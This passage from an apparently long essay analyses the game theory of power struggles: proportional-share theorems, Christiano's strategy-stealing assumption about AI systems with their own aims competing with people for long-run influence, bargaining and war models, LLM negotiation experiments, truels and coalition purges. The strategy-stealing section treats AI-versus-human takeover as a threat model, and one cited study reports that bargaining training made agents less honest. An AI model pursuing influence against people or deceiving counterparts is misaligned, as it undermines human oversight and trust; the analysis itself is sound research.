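To see the proof, suppose 100 players form two coalitions, one of 80 and one of 20, so that *k* is 5. The 80 divide into four groups of 20, and each group independently uses the strategy of the opposing 20. The game treats all players alike, so the five groups, which have the same size and strategy, must each expect one fifth of the prize. The coalition of 80 therefore expects four fifths.

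The coalition can't expect copying to win it more than a share in proportion to its size, because a copied strategy works only as well for the copier as for its inventor. When a reader pointed out that the theorem might prove less than it seemed to, Taylor agreed that it guarantees a majority only a proportional share, and called this unsurprising.

If the prize can't be divided, an expected share is a probability of winning it. A coalition of 80 that relies on copying wins the presidency four times in five. That is a large advantage, but it falls short of the predictive reading, and the shortfall is much greater at 60 to 40.

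A coalition of 60 can't even be sure of 60%. It contains more than half of the players but less than two thirds, so the theorem guarantees it only one half. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that no general theorem could guarantee more. For example, five players each start with one unit and choose red or blue. Everyone in the larger group then pays one unit, and the smaller group divides the money. If two allies choose different colours, the best the other three can do is to split two and one, which puts three players in one group and two in the other. Two members of the coalition of three then pay one unit each and the third receives 1.5, so the coalition, with 60% of the players, ends with 2.5 of the 5 units, or half of the total.

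In some other games a majority can get far more than its proportional share. Taylor describes one in which each player names a number and only those who name the most popular number get anything. If there are enough numbers to choose from, a majority can secretly agree on a random one that outsiders are unlikely to guess, and so take almost everything. A large coalition can therefore count on roughly a proportional share, and whether it can get more depends on the game.

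The theorem makes the strong assumption that every player has the same options, so nobody holds an office, controls a timetable or is closer to the arsenal. The only resource in the model is the number of players on one's side. Since the model has no incumbents, the theorem can't support the incumbent reading.

Taylor also acknowledged that copying is harder in practice than in the model, because the right way to gain resources depends on a party's circumstances. A party strong in the countryside can't just repeat what its rival did in the cities. It has to work out how the rival turns its circumstances into a plan, and then do the same with its own. Small groups may find it easier to spy on large ones than the reverse, but this is a less serious problem because the copying strategy doesn't require the whole majority to share a secret. Each group within it has to coordinate only as well as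 the minority does.

### Strategies that the other side cannot copy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) applied Taylor's theorem to a future in which AI systems compete with people for influence. He imagined that people control 99% of the world's resources and AI systems with their own aims control 1%. If people can copy whatever the AI systems do, they should end up with about 99% of the long-run influence.

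He called the premise the strategy-stealing assumption: for any strategy an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that gains a similar amount of "flexible" influence, which they can decide how to use later. The name recalls an argument about board games such as Hex, in which two players take turns building a path across a board. If the second player had a sure way to win, the first could make any opening move and then use that method, so the second player can't have one. The first player always wins under perfect play, although, as Fu and colleagues note, nobody knows the winning strategy except on smaller boards.

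Christiano finds the assumption most plausible for gathering resources, because one side can do exactly what the other does and put the money into a different bank account. He admits that he has no clean argument for it in general. Another researcher, Wei Dai, suggested that it was really a goal to work towards. Christiano replied that he had meant it as an assumption for the sake of argument, but agreed that the goal could use a better name. Taylor proved that copying yields a proportional share in a symmetric game, but neither she nor Christiano proved that real contests are symmetric enough for this result to apply.

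Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. Several of them apply just as well to struggles between human factions.

Some causes are easier to argue for than others. A faction that promises to halve the price of bread may win more supporters than one that promises to reform the courts, even if both have the same money and equally good speechwriters. The reformers can copy their rival's campaign style, but they can't copy its promise without changing what they stand for.

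It is also easier to coordinate around a simple aim. A general's supporters can agree to keep him in power with little discussion, whereas an opposition that agrees only on removing him may split over everything else. If its members won't act together, counting their combined resources overstates their strength. Similarly, it is easier to build institutions, or AI systems, that pursue a goal when one can check whether they have achieved it. A ruler can tell whether the secret police have kept the opposition off the streets much more easily than citizens can tell whether an agency has governed fairly.

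Some forms of attack hurt one side more than the other. Christiano worries that people need food, air and safety, which machines can do without. In a civil war, guerrillas can cut power lines they don't depend on, but a government that cut them would harm its own supporters. Christiano also lists threats of mutual ruin, but those matter only when the sides can lose together, so they fall outside a constant-sum contest.

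These failures suggest that step 1 of the argument, which named skill, resources and chance, should also have included a faction's aims. Aims affect how much power a faction can get from a given stock of troops or money. Two sides with equal skill and resources can still have unequal prospects if one side's aim is easier to explain, check or unite around. Either a government or its challengers may have this advantage.

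A faction can gain by working mainly with people who share its values, but a small faction has fewer such people, so it sometimes cannot copy a larger faction's strategy. Christiano writes that a majority can steal strategies from a minority, "but not the other way around", which favours the side that is already strong.

His example of a parliament with obscure rules comes closest to an ordinary power struggle. Someone who knows the rules may find manoeuvres that help one set of values and that the other side can't imitate. Suppose one party has 52 seats in a chamber and the other has 49, but the speaker belongs to the smaller party and decides when votes take place. Each week there is a 5% chance that illness and travel keep at least four members of the larger party away while everyone in the smaller party is present. If the speaker can wait up to 26 weeks for such a week, the smaller party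 has about a 74% chance of passing its bill. The larger party may have an equally good adviser, but it can't use this strategy because it doesn't control the timetable.

In such a case, good play on both sides makes position more important than a count of seats would suggest. This supports the idea that structural resources matter, but it also shows that they can't be added up to tell which side is stronger. Christiano thinks a group might restore the balance if it kept the option of setting up a different parliamentary system, though he isn't sure that even this would work. For the larger party in the example, that would mean using its 52 votes to replace the speaker, provided the speaker allows the vote.

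## When the sides can bargain, threaten or choose how hard to fight

In most power struggles, fighting destroys things that both sides want, so the contest is not constant-sum. A civil war ruins the tax base, and a bitter leadership contest can make a party lose the next election. Both sides then have a reason to settle, and the balance of resources may affect the terms without either side winning a fight.

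### The bargaining range

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states ever fight when both would be better off agreeing in advance to the settlement the war would produce. His reasoning applies to any two sides that can either divide a prize or fight for all of it.

Suppose side A would win a fight with probability *p*, and fighting would cost the two sides *c*_A and *c*_B, measured as fractions of the prize. Fighting is then worth *p* − *c*_A to A and 1 − *p* − *c*_B to B. If neither side likes gambling for its own sake, both prefer a peaceful deal that gives A a share *x* whenever

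*p* − *c*_A < *x* < *p* + *c*_B

Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. If A would win a prize worth 1 with probability 0.7, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins, then fighting is worth 0.6 to A and 0.2 to B. Any deal that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8 is therefore better for both than fighting.

Resources can therefore decide a struggle through concessions, without any fighting. If A recruits more troops and its chance of winning rises to 0.8, the range moves up to between 0.7 and 0.9. Outsiders may notice only that a ministry has changed hands, and a historian who counts only coups and wars would miss such cases.

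The balance of force fixes the range of possible deals, but other things determine where in that range the deal falls. In Fearon's simplest model, one side changes the situation and the other must accept it or fight. With complete information, the side that moves first takes as much as the other will accept without fighting. A gets 0.8 if it moves first and 0.6 if B does, so moving first is worth as much to A here as 20 percentage points in the chance of winning. The costs of fighting matter too. If fighting would cost B 0.3, A could demand the whole prize.

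The predictive reading fits such settlements badly, because the weaker side keeps something. To test the incumbent reading, suppose A is the government. If it already holds 75% of the prize, neither side can gain by threatening to fight. If it holds 95%, a well-advised challenger will see that it can demand at least another 15%. Equal near-optimal play would thus protect incumbents whose share matches their strength, but not those whose reputation has won them more than their strength justifies.

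A presidency is harder to divide than territory or money. Fearon thinks the sides can usually overcome this by paying compensation, trading one issue for another or taking turns. He mentions Mafia families that apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that when fighting causes losses, there is always a lottery that both sides prefer to fighting. For example, a lottery that gives A a 70% chance of winning leaves the sides with prospects of 0.7 and 0.3, compared with 0.6 and 0.2 from fighting. However, the side that loses the draw can still start a war.

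### Why fights still happen

One reason is that each side knows things about its own strength and determination that the other does not. Suppose A has a 70% chance of winning and would suffer losses of 0.1 from fighting. A doesn't know whether B's losses would be 0.05 or 0.25, and thinks the two equally likely. B is certain to accept an offer of 0.25, which leaves A with 0.75. If A offers only 0.05, half the time B accepts and A keeps 0.95, and half the time B fights and A can expect 0.6. The average is 0.775, so A does best to offer 0.05, and this creates a 50% risk of war even though neither side has made a mistake.

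A has no reason to believe what B says about how much a war would harm it, because B would claim to be ready to fight whether or not this was true. A signal that requires some sacrifice, such as mobilising troops, is more convincing, but it can cause the war it was meant to prevent.

Revealing one's strength can also reduce it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. According to Fearon, Japan could not have persuaded the Russians by talking, and explaining its plans would have made those plans less likely to work.

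Better advice would resolve some disagreements of this kind. If two sides are dividing $100, can fight for it at a cost of $20 each, and are both sure of winning, neither will accept less than $80. If both realise that the odds are even, each will settle for anything above $30. Fearon distinguishes disagreements caused by secret information from disagreements between people who have the same facts but find them too complex to analyse correctly. Near-perfect advisers would remove the second kind, but the first could remain, because they would probably be as good at keeping secrets as at guessing them.

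The other main reason for fighting is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it later. Suppose rebels have a 30% chance of defeating a government now, but will have a 60% chance once foreign weapons arrive. A war would destroy a fifth of the prize. If the government attacks now, it can expect 56% of the original prize (0.7 × 0.8). If it waits, the rebels will be able to demand 48% (0.6 × 0.8). The government attacks now because waiting would leave it with only 52%.

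Both sides would have preferred a lasting deal giving the government 60% and the rebels 40%, since the rebels can expect only 24% from a war now. But the rebels would gain by breaking that deal once the weapons arrive. Powell shows that fighting follows whenever power shifts so quickly that the change exceeds what the sides would save by keeping the peace. In this example, where both sides care mainly about the long run, any rise of more than 25 percentage points in the rebels' chance of winning is enough to cause a war.

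An advantage from striking first creates the same problem. Suppose an officer's coup would succeed 60% of the time if it came as a surprise, but only 20% of the time if the president moved first, and a fight would again destroy a fifth of the prize. To accept peace, the officer needs at least 48% of the prize and the president at least 64%, which adds up to 112%. Fearon doubts that this often causes wars between states by itself, though it makes other disputes harder to settle. The danger is probably greater in coups, where so much depends on surprise.

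Divisions within a side can also prevent a deal. Powell describes a governing faction that may gain from a foreign war because victory would help it stay in office. Suppose the country would win 70% of the time and war would destroy a tenth of the prize. Whichever faction holds office keeps 80% of the country's resources. The governing faction has a 50% chance of staying in office if it settles and an 80% chance if it fights and wins. A united country would accept 63% of the prize, but this faction needs about 86%, and the foreign rival will concede no more than 73%.

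Keeping the peace can cost so much that a side prefers to fight. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. A ruler who pays for a huge palace guard every year might similarly decide that crushing the opposition once would be cheaper.

Better advice does not remove these motives, and it may make the sides act on them sooner. Powell argues that Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming more certain of what Hitler wanted, because it was unwilling to concede that much. He also notes that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, by which time the fighters usually understood one another well. Ignorance is therefore unlikely to explain why they kept fighting.

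A good adviser could still find deals that avoid a commitment problem. Fearon points out that a side whose power is growing may benefit from giving some of it away, to avoid being attacked while it is weak. The rebels, for instance, might let a neutral country hold half the weapons. This works only if someone can transfer or limit the source of power, which is easier with weapons than with popularity.

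We also can't predict from these causes exactly when a fight will start. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin landed heads. If that's right, whether the sides fight depends partly on chance, as does who wins.

### The side that minds ruin more

Threats can change the terms of a settlement even when neither side has more resources. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption works best in a constant-sum contest, and Wei Dai devised a small game to show how it can fail in other contests. In the game, at most one of two players, A and B, can win. They value the possible outcomes as follows.

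| | A wins | B wins | Both lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to A | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Value to B | 0 | 3 | 0 |

A moves first and can press a button, pass or surrender. If A presses, there is a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both lose. If A surrenders, B wins. If A passes, B has the same three options, with the same odds of winning by pressing. If B also passes, each has a 50% chance of winning.

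The game can be solved by starting at the end. If A has passed, B gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 on average from pressing, 1.5 from passing and nothing from surrendering, so B will press. A can work this out in advance, so it expects only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from passing. Pressing gives A 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 on average and surrendering gives it 2, so A surrenders at once.

The two players plan perfectly and have equally powerful buttons, and A moves first. B still wins because A would rather see B win than risk ruin, while B doesn't care whether A wins or both lose. A would surrender even if its button were somewhat better than B's, since pressing is better for A than surrendering only if the button works more than two thirds of the time.

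More strength can even hurt B. Suppose B would win 65% of the time if both players passed. B would then expect 1.95 from passing and 1.8 from pressing, so its threat to press would no longer be believable. A would pass too, expecting 0.35 × 3 + 0.65 × 2 = 2.35, and B's expected result would fall from 3 to 1.95.

People who replied to Dai disagreed about how much the example matters. One agreed that others had too readily treated the assumption as a proven result. Another thought that if people could fully trust their AI systems, those who care mainly about the very long run would be in a nearly constant-sum contest, because they would be competing for a largely fixed stock of resources in space. This person also expected negotiation to be fairly easy. Dai answered that negotiation is easy in the game too and nobody presses the button, but the more cautious player still loses out. In a further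 reply, a commenter pointed out that only about two of Christiano's reasons for doubting the assumption depend on the contest not being constant-sum, so the game illustrates only part of his list.

The game does not show how often real factions are in this situation. The clearest parallel is a government that cares about the country and faces a general who would risk a civil war to rule it. If both have excellent advisers, the government will understand the general's threat perfectly and may give way for that reason. The general's advantage comes from what he wants, not from any of the four structural resources.

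### Choosing how hard to fight

In the same exchange, Dai sketched a contest in which the sides choose how much to spend. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second, which they divide in proportion to what each spends on the race. In equilibrium, each spends half of what it owns and gets half of the second galaxy, so it ends with 0.75 of a galaxy, compared with 1 if they had split the second galaxy without racing. The person who expected easy negotiation doubted that a real race would use up so much, because a tiny fraction of the resources might be enough to send probes at nearly the highest possible speed.

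The two players in that example start out equal. In 1991 the economist Jack Hirshleifer examined players who start out unequal and described a "paradox of power", in which the poorer side often improves its position relative to the richer one.

In his model, each side divides its resources between production and fighting. Whatever the two produce goes into a common pool, and fighting determines how they share it. If the sides start with *R*₁ and *R*₂ and spend *F*₁ and *F*₂ on fighting, side 1 ends up with

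[*F*₁ᵐ/(*F*₁ᵐ + *F*₂ᵐ)] × (*R*₁ + *R*₂ − *F*₁ − *F*₂)

The first part is side 1's share and the second is the pool. The exponent *m* measures how decisive fighting is. A side that puts in twice the other's effort gets twice the other's share if *m* is 1, and 16 times the other's share if *m* is 4.

Suppose side 1 has 70 units of resources, side 2 has 30, and *m* is 1. Each should move resources into fighting until the gain from a larger share equals the loss from a smaller pool. For side 1 this means *F*₁(*F*₁ + *F*₂) = *F*₂ × pool, and for side 2 it means *F*₂(*F*₁ + *F*₂) = *F*₁ × pool. Both can be true only if *F*₁ = *F*₂, and then the pool is twice what each side puts into fighting. The pool is also 100 minus what both sides put into fighting, so each puts in 25. They split the remaining 50 equally, and each ends with 25.

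The richer side has lost its whole lead even though neither side has made a mistake. The poorer side spends five sixths of its resources on fighting because most of what it can gain comes from the richer side's production. The richer side could spend more on fighting, but it would then put less into the pool, half of which it keeps.

A more decisive contest gives a different result, because the poorer side runs out of resources to fight with.

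| *m* | Poorer side spends | Richer side spends | Richer side's share | Poorer side ends with | Richer side ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 30 | 33.2 | 55% | 16.6 | 20.3 |
| 4 | 30 | 37.6 | 71% | 9.4 | 23.1 |
| 8 | 30 | 37.5 | 86% | 4.7 | 27.8 |

The richer side starts with 70% of the total, so it improves its relative position only when *m* is above about 3.8. Even then, both sides end with less than they started with.

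Good planning can also help the poorer side more. If *m* is 1 and both sides carelessly spend half their resources on fighting, the richer side ends with 35 and the poorer with 15. If both then get perfect advice, each ends with 25. So step 3 of the argument, that equal skill leaves resources to decide the outcome, fails in this model unless fighting is decisive enough.

The result depends on resources having another use. In the tug-of-war that Fu and colleagues studied, leftover money was worthless, so the poorer player could not make up the difference by spending a larger share of its budget. An election campaign that is allowed to spend its donations on nothing else is closer to the tug-of-war. A business owner deciding how much profit to put into politics is closer to Hirshleifer's model, except that much of that profit may be safe from any opponent, whereas in the model all production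 is at risk.

Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the model in 24 experiments with 279 people. Some participants kept the same partner throughout, and others changed partners every round. Their choices were generally much closer to the equilibrium, in which each side looks after itself, than to the cooperative plan that would have earned the pair the most. Choices drifted somewhat towards cooperation, especially between fixed partners.

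Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam (2019) report in *The Effects of Conflict Budget on the Intensity of Conflict* that the results also supported the paradox of power. In a later chapter, *The Paradox of Power*, Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (2008) conclude that the richer side gains relative to the poorer side only when conflict is decisive enough, and use the paradox to explain why politics sometimes redistributes income from rich to poor.

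Baik and colleagues ran a different test, in which groups of three students competed for a prize of 180 tokens over 25 rounds. Bidding more raised a student's chance of winning, but nobody got a bid back. Students kept whatever they didn't bid. In equilibrium, each student should bid 40 tokens, however large the budget.

| Budget per round | Average bid |
|---|---|
| 90 | 46 |
| 180 | 70 |
| 540 | 46 |

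The students with the largest budgets bid no more than those with the smallest. Baik and colleagues suggest that winning matters less to people who already have plenty. Students with the middle budget also bid less when they received a fixed payment that they could not use for bidding, which supports this explanation. Everyone in a group had the same budget, so the experiment does not show how people bid against richer or poorer rivals. The results suggest that a faction's wealth does not reliably predict how hard it will fight.

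Repeated contact can reduce fighting or increase it. Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues found in a similar game that people put much less effort into fighting when they met repeatedly, because some groups stopped fighting altogether, often after a lot of conflict at the start. But *The Costs of Conflict* describes a model and experiment by McBride and Skaperdas in which the prospect of meeting again made conflict more likely. This would make sense if winning today makes a side stronger tomorrow. *The Costs of Conflict* also argues that such models usually assume a fight with fists destroys as much as a fight with tanks, an assumption that affects how much cooperation they predict.

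### When the same AI model bargains for both sides

If one AI model negotiates for both sides, neither has a better negotiator, so the effect of unequal circumstances should be easier to see. In the main part of *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, each of nine models bargained with a copy of itself over a supply contract, 2,160 times in all. In one version of the instructions, every round of delay cost the buyer 60% of the value of a deal and the seller only 10%, and another version reversed these figures. In further negotiations, leading models from three companies bargained with one another.

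| Buyer's share of the gains | Perfect bargaining | Same model on both sides | Leading models from different companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay hurts the buyer more | 13% | 40% | 46% |
| Delay hurts the seller more | 91% | 71% | 81% |

The side that could more easily wait did better, as theory predicts, but its advantage was less than half as large as it would have been under perfect bargaining. If the models had played near-optimally, the buyer's circumstances would have mattered much more. This supports the explanatory reading, at least for this kind of bargaining. It also means that giving everyone the same AI model does not guarantee near-optimal play. With a larger reasoning budget, GPT-5.2 came closer to perfect bargaining by reaching agreement sooner and so losing less to delay, but it divided the gains in the same way.

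The model could also favour one role. Averaged over all conditions, the buyer got 91% of the gains when Alibaba's Qwen3-Max bargained with itself, but 38% when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did. So even when both sides have identical advisers, the outcome may depend on a bias in the adviser that is unrelated to either side's resources.

A faction could also tell its negotiator to bargain as if delay did it no harm, whether or not that is true. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* treats this as an option for anyone who uses such a system. But the experiment gave each model the other's stated patience and no reason to doubt it. Real opponents would suspect a bluff, as the German government did when Russia warned it in July 1914.

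Weaker models sometimes barely responded to their circumstances. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, had four small OpenAI models bargain against copies of themselves over a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. In six scenarios, the instructions gave one or both sides better or worse alternatives to a deal, and less or more time pressure. With full details of the house, GPT-4o-mini settled at a median of $225,000 in every scenario. GPT-o4-mini's median price was lower when the seller was strong ($226,300) than when the buyer was ($235,000), the opposite of what bargaining strength should produce. Much stronger models have since replaced these, so these results are weak evidence about the advisers of late 2026.

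More recent work still finds that an advantage does not always lead to a better deal. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), AI agents that knew what the other side wanted described it accurately but did not reliably gain from this knowledge. The opening offers largely determined the final agreements. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found that prices for a camera were lower when the buyer made the first offer. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, by contrast, going first hardly mattered. Buyers got 54% of the gains when they went first and 53% when they did not.

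Practice may not lead to fairer or more efficient deals either. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) studied buyers and sellers who each privately knew what prices they could get elsewhere. Training an agent to get more for itself made it a stronger but less honest bargainer. When both sides had this training, the outcome favoured the seller instead of settling near the midpoint, and the two sides together gained less than untrained agents did. This fits Fearon's account, in which two capable sides can miss a good deal because each has a reason to mislead the other.

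## When there are three or more factions

A weak faction facing a single rival can fight, settle or surrender. When there is a third faction, the weak one can also stand back while the other two fight, or join one of them against the other. Better planning makes these two extra options more valuable, which often hurts the strongest faction.

### A duel with three shooters

*DTP-Math-Circle*, a set of probability exercises from ICTS, describes a paintball game with three players. Ann hits her target a third of the time, Ben two thirds of the time and Cara always. They take turns to fire, in that order, until only one remains, and each wants to be the last. Anyone may miss on purpose. The puzzle is usually told as a gunfight. Marksmanship corresponds to armed force, which planning can't change, and planning consists of choosing a target.

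If all three are alive on Cara's turn, she shoots Ben, because Ann is less likely to hit her afterwards. Ben knows this, so he has to fire at Cara on his turn.

Ann's choice depends on what happens when only two shooters remain. As Ferguson, in *Choice of Weapons for the Truel*, shows, a shooter with accuracy *x* who fires first against one with accuracy *y* wins with probability

*x*/(*x* + *y* − *xy*)

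because the first shot either hits or, if both miss, the duel starts again. Ann therefore beats Ben 3/7 of the time if she fires first.

Suppose Ann misses on purpose. Ben hits Cara with probability 2/3, and Ann then has the first shot at Ben. If Ben misses, Cara kills him and Ann has one shot at Cara before Cara kills her too. The chances of survival are:

- Ann: 2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63, or about 40%
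- Ben: 2/3 × 4/7 = 24/63, or about 38%
- Cara: 1/3 × 2/3 = 14/63, or about 22%

If Ann fires at Cara instead, a hit gives Ben the first shot at her, and her overall chance of survival falls to 31%. If she fires at Ben, a hit leaves her facing Cara, who never misses, and her chance is 26%. Ann's best option, as the worst shot, is therefore to miss on purpose. Cara is the least likely of the three to survive, even though she is the best shot.

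The order of firing favours Ann, but the strongest shooter can also do worst when a random draw decides who fires next. *Truels, or the survival of the weakest* considers this version. The figures below are for shooters who hit 100%, 80% and 50% of the time. The left-hand results come from that paper, and the others follow from a formula by the economist Martin Shubik.

| Accuracy | Chance of winning if everyone aims at their weaker opponent | Chance of winning if everyone aims at their stronger opponent |
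|---|---|---|
| 100% | 58% | 29% |
| 80% | 35% | 35% |
| 50% | 7% | 36% |

In the only equilibrium, each shooter aims at the stronger of their two opponents. All three plan equally badly in one column and equally well in the other, so the skill gap is zero in both. Better planning by everyone halves the best shooter's chance of winning and multiplies the worst shooter's by five. This happens without any deal because the two weaker shooters both aim at the strongest.

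A large enough lead in accuracy still makes the best shooter the favourite. With accuracies of 100%, 50% and 20%, the best shooter wins 49% of the time under good play, compared with 69% when each shooter aims at the weaker of their two opponents.

Ferguson also let the players choose their accuracy, one after another, before a random-order duel. The first chooses 50%, the second 100% and the third slightly less than 50%. The third player wins about 42% of the time, and the second, who never misses, wins only a third of the time. Similarly, a faction might prefer not to look strongest, at least until its rivals have fought each other.

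These results assume that each player wants to be the only survivor. *On the Nash Equilibria of a Simple Discounted Duel* (2023) quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who remarked that a player who passes gives opponents no reason to shoot back if they care only about their own survival. If all three players care only about staying alive, they can all keep passing. Party leaders who would settle for a cabinet seat may be in this position, unlike generals who each want to be president.

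### Coalitions that hold together

Factions can also form alliances, but the members may turn on one another once they have won. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) models which alliances would survive if everyone foresaw this danger.

1. Each member of a ruling group has a known amount of power, such as guns or loyal followers.
2. A coalition is winning if it has more than half of the group's total power. (The model also allows higher thresholds.) It can then remove everyone else.
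3. A winning coalition must also be self-enforcing, which means that no smaller coalition inside it is both winning within it and self-enforcing itself. One person alone is always self-enforcing.
4. The members who remain share the spoils in proportion to their power. Each prefers partners with as little power as possible, so the coalition that takes over is the winning, self-enforcing one with the least total power. If no smaller coalition qualifies, the whole group stays.

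Two people with unequal power never form a self-enforcing coalition, because the stronger can remove the weaker. A coalition of three is self-enforcing if no member has more power than the other two combined. Any two could remove the third, but the stronger of them would then remove the weaker, so the weaker refuses to take part.

Suppose four people have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10. The first three have 12 of the 22 units of power, which is enough to win, and 5 is less than 3 + 4, so their coalition holds. Any group of three that includes the strongest person fails, because the other two have at most 9 units between them. The three weaker people therefore remove the strongest.

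Factions with powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10 remove the weakest instead. If the three weaker factions removed the strongest, the one with 7 would outweigh the other two combined. The faction with 10 would likewise outweigh the weakest combined with either of the others. Only the factions with 4, 7 and 10 can trust one another, because 10 is less than 4 + 7.

More power therefore doesn't always give a member a larger share of the spoils. For example, suppose three members have powers of 3, 4 and 5. A fourth member with a power of 4.5 joins the 3 and the 4 to remove the 5, and gets 39% of the spoils. If the fourth member's power is between 5 and 12, the others remove that member, who gets nothing. If it is above 12, the fourth member rules alone. A member with a power of 4.5 would therefore lose their share by recruiting enough soldiers to pass 5, unless they could recruit enough at once to pass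 12.

Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the most powerful member stays only if strong enough to win alone or weak enough to belong to a self-enforcing coalition. Under simple majority rule, belonging to such a coalition means having less power than one's partners combined. The most powerful member is most at risk when the others together have more power, but would have less without the weakest of them. Every smaller coalition that includes the most powerful member then fails, so either the whole group stays together or that member is removed.

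The number of members also matters. If their powers are nearly but not exactly equal, only groups of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on hold together. In a group of four, three members could safely remove the fourth. A group of seven holds together because removing anyone would take a coalition of at least four, and a remaining group of four, five or six would itself break up.

### Stalin's Politburo

Acemoglu and colleagues apply the model to the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's highest body. In their illustration, Stalin has a power of 20, Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the security apparatus, has 10, and three other members have 3, 4 and 5.

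With all five members alive, nobody can safely remove anyone. Stalin has 20 units and the other four have 22 between them, so he needs an accomplice. Nobody will help him, because once any of the four was gone, he would outweigh the rest combined. The four could remove Stalin together, but the members with 3, 4 and 5 units would then remove Beria, who has 10. Beria therefore needs Stalin alive, even though Stalin is the only member he could not resist alone.

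When the 20 dies, the remaining powers are 3, 4, 5 and 10, and the model predicts that the 10 will fall. After Stalin died in March 1953, Beria looked like the most powerful man in the country, but his colleagues had him arrested that June, and he was dead by the end of the year. Acemoglu and colleagues also point to the death of another senior member, Andrei Zhdanov, in 1948, after which his rivals moved against his associates. In both cases, a death that nobody in the model had planned upset a balance that had protected others.

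This is a good illustration but weak evidence, because nobody measured those powers independently of the outcome. Under the model, the three remaining members should also have stayed together, but Nikita Khrushchev had pushed Georgy Malenkov out of the premiership by 1955, and in 1957 he defeated an attempt by Malenkov and others to remove him. Their relative power may have changed, or they may never have planned as carefully as the model assumes.

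### What the coalition model takes for granted

The strongest member in the 3, 4, 5, 10 example loses partly because nobody can make a binding promise. The 3 would get 25% of the spoils in a coalition with the 4 and the 5. The 10 could offer the 3 30% instead, and together they would have enough power to win. But once the 4 and the 5 were gone, the 10 could remove the 3. Two-sided struggles have similar commitment problems. If an outside body could enforce the deal, the 4 and the 5 would have to outbid the 10, and the strongest member would have a real chance.

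The model also assumes that everyone knows everyone else's power. The conspirators have 12 units against 10, so a small error about their enemy's strength could defeat them. They also have to judge each other's strength correctly. If the 5 secretly has 8 units, the 3 and the 4 will help remove the 10 and then find that their partner is stronger than the two of them combined. The 10 might warn them of this, but it would have reason to do so even if the warning were false. As in two-sided bargaining, better advisers would not necessarily remove such doubts.

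In the model, losers never come back. Execution ensures this, but exile may not. If the faction with 10 escapes with its forces intact, the three winners must remain united, because no two of them together have more than 9. The threat might keep them loyal to one another for years, but any one of them could also bring the exile back and overthrow the other two.

Finally, the members must care enough about the future. *Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?* (2009), by the same three economists, considers rulers who weigh the immediate gain from a purge against the danger of being purged next. Suppose the 3, the 4 and the 5 divide the spoils every year. If the 3 helps the 4 to remove the 5, the 3's share rises from 25% to 43% for a year, after which the 4 removes the 3. The 3 gains from this betrayal only if it values each year's spoils at less than 5/12 of the previous year's.

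The three-member junta survives if the 3 is far-sighted and refuses, but ends in one-man rule if the 3 is impatient and accepts. An adviser could prevent the purge if the 3 hasn't thought about next year, but not if the 3 is old, ill or in debt and wants the money now.

### When winners absorb the losers

Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the power of a removed member disappears. But a general who defeats a rival may take over that rival's battalions and use them against the next rival. Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch (2017) study this possibility in *The Strategy of Conquest* and reach a very different result.

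Their model has several kingdoms, some of which border one another. In each round, a random draw picks a ruler, who may stay at peace or attack one neighbour after another until a defeat. The winner of each war takes everything the loser had. If the two sides have resources *x* and *y*, the first wins with probability

*x*ᵐ/(*x*ᵐ + *y*ᵐ)

where *m* is the measure of decisiveness from Hirshleifer's model.

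The result depends mainly on whether *m* is above or below 1. Suppose a ruler with 2 units fights one with 1. If *m* is 2, the richer ruler wins 80% of the time and can expect 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 units, a gain of 0.4. If *m* is 0.5, the richer ruler wins 59% of the time and can expect 1.8 units, a loss. So war increases the richer side's expected wealth when *m* is above 1 and the poorer side's when it is below 1.

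Whether a ruler should wait while others fight, as Ann did, also depends on *m*. Waiting is a good plan only if the survivor of the other fight won't be much more dangerous. If three rulers have 1 unit each and *m* is 2, a ruler who attacks both rivals in turn wins with probability 1/2 × 4/5 = 40%, while one who waits and then fights the merged kingdom wins 20% of the time. If *m* is 0.5, attacking wins 29% of the time and waiting wins 41%.

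Dziubiński and colleagues prove that when *m* is above 1 and a chain of borders connects all the kingdoms, every ruler attacks while at least three remain, and the wars end only when one ruler has everything. Even the poorest attack, because waiting would leave them facing a larger enemy.

But that ruler need not be the one who started with the most. Suppose the four members with powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10 are kingdoms that all border one another. Working backwards from the last war gives the following chances.

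| Starting resources | Share of total resources | Chance of conquering everyone, *m* = 2 | Chance of conquering everyone, *m* extremely large | Share of spoils in the coalition model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 11% | 0% | 25% |
| 4 | 18% | 16% | 42% | 33% |
| 5 | 23% | 21% | 25% | 42% |
| 10 | 45% | 53% | 33% | 0% |

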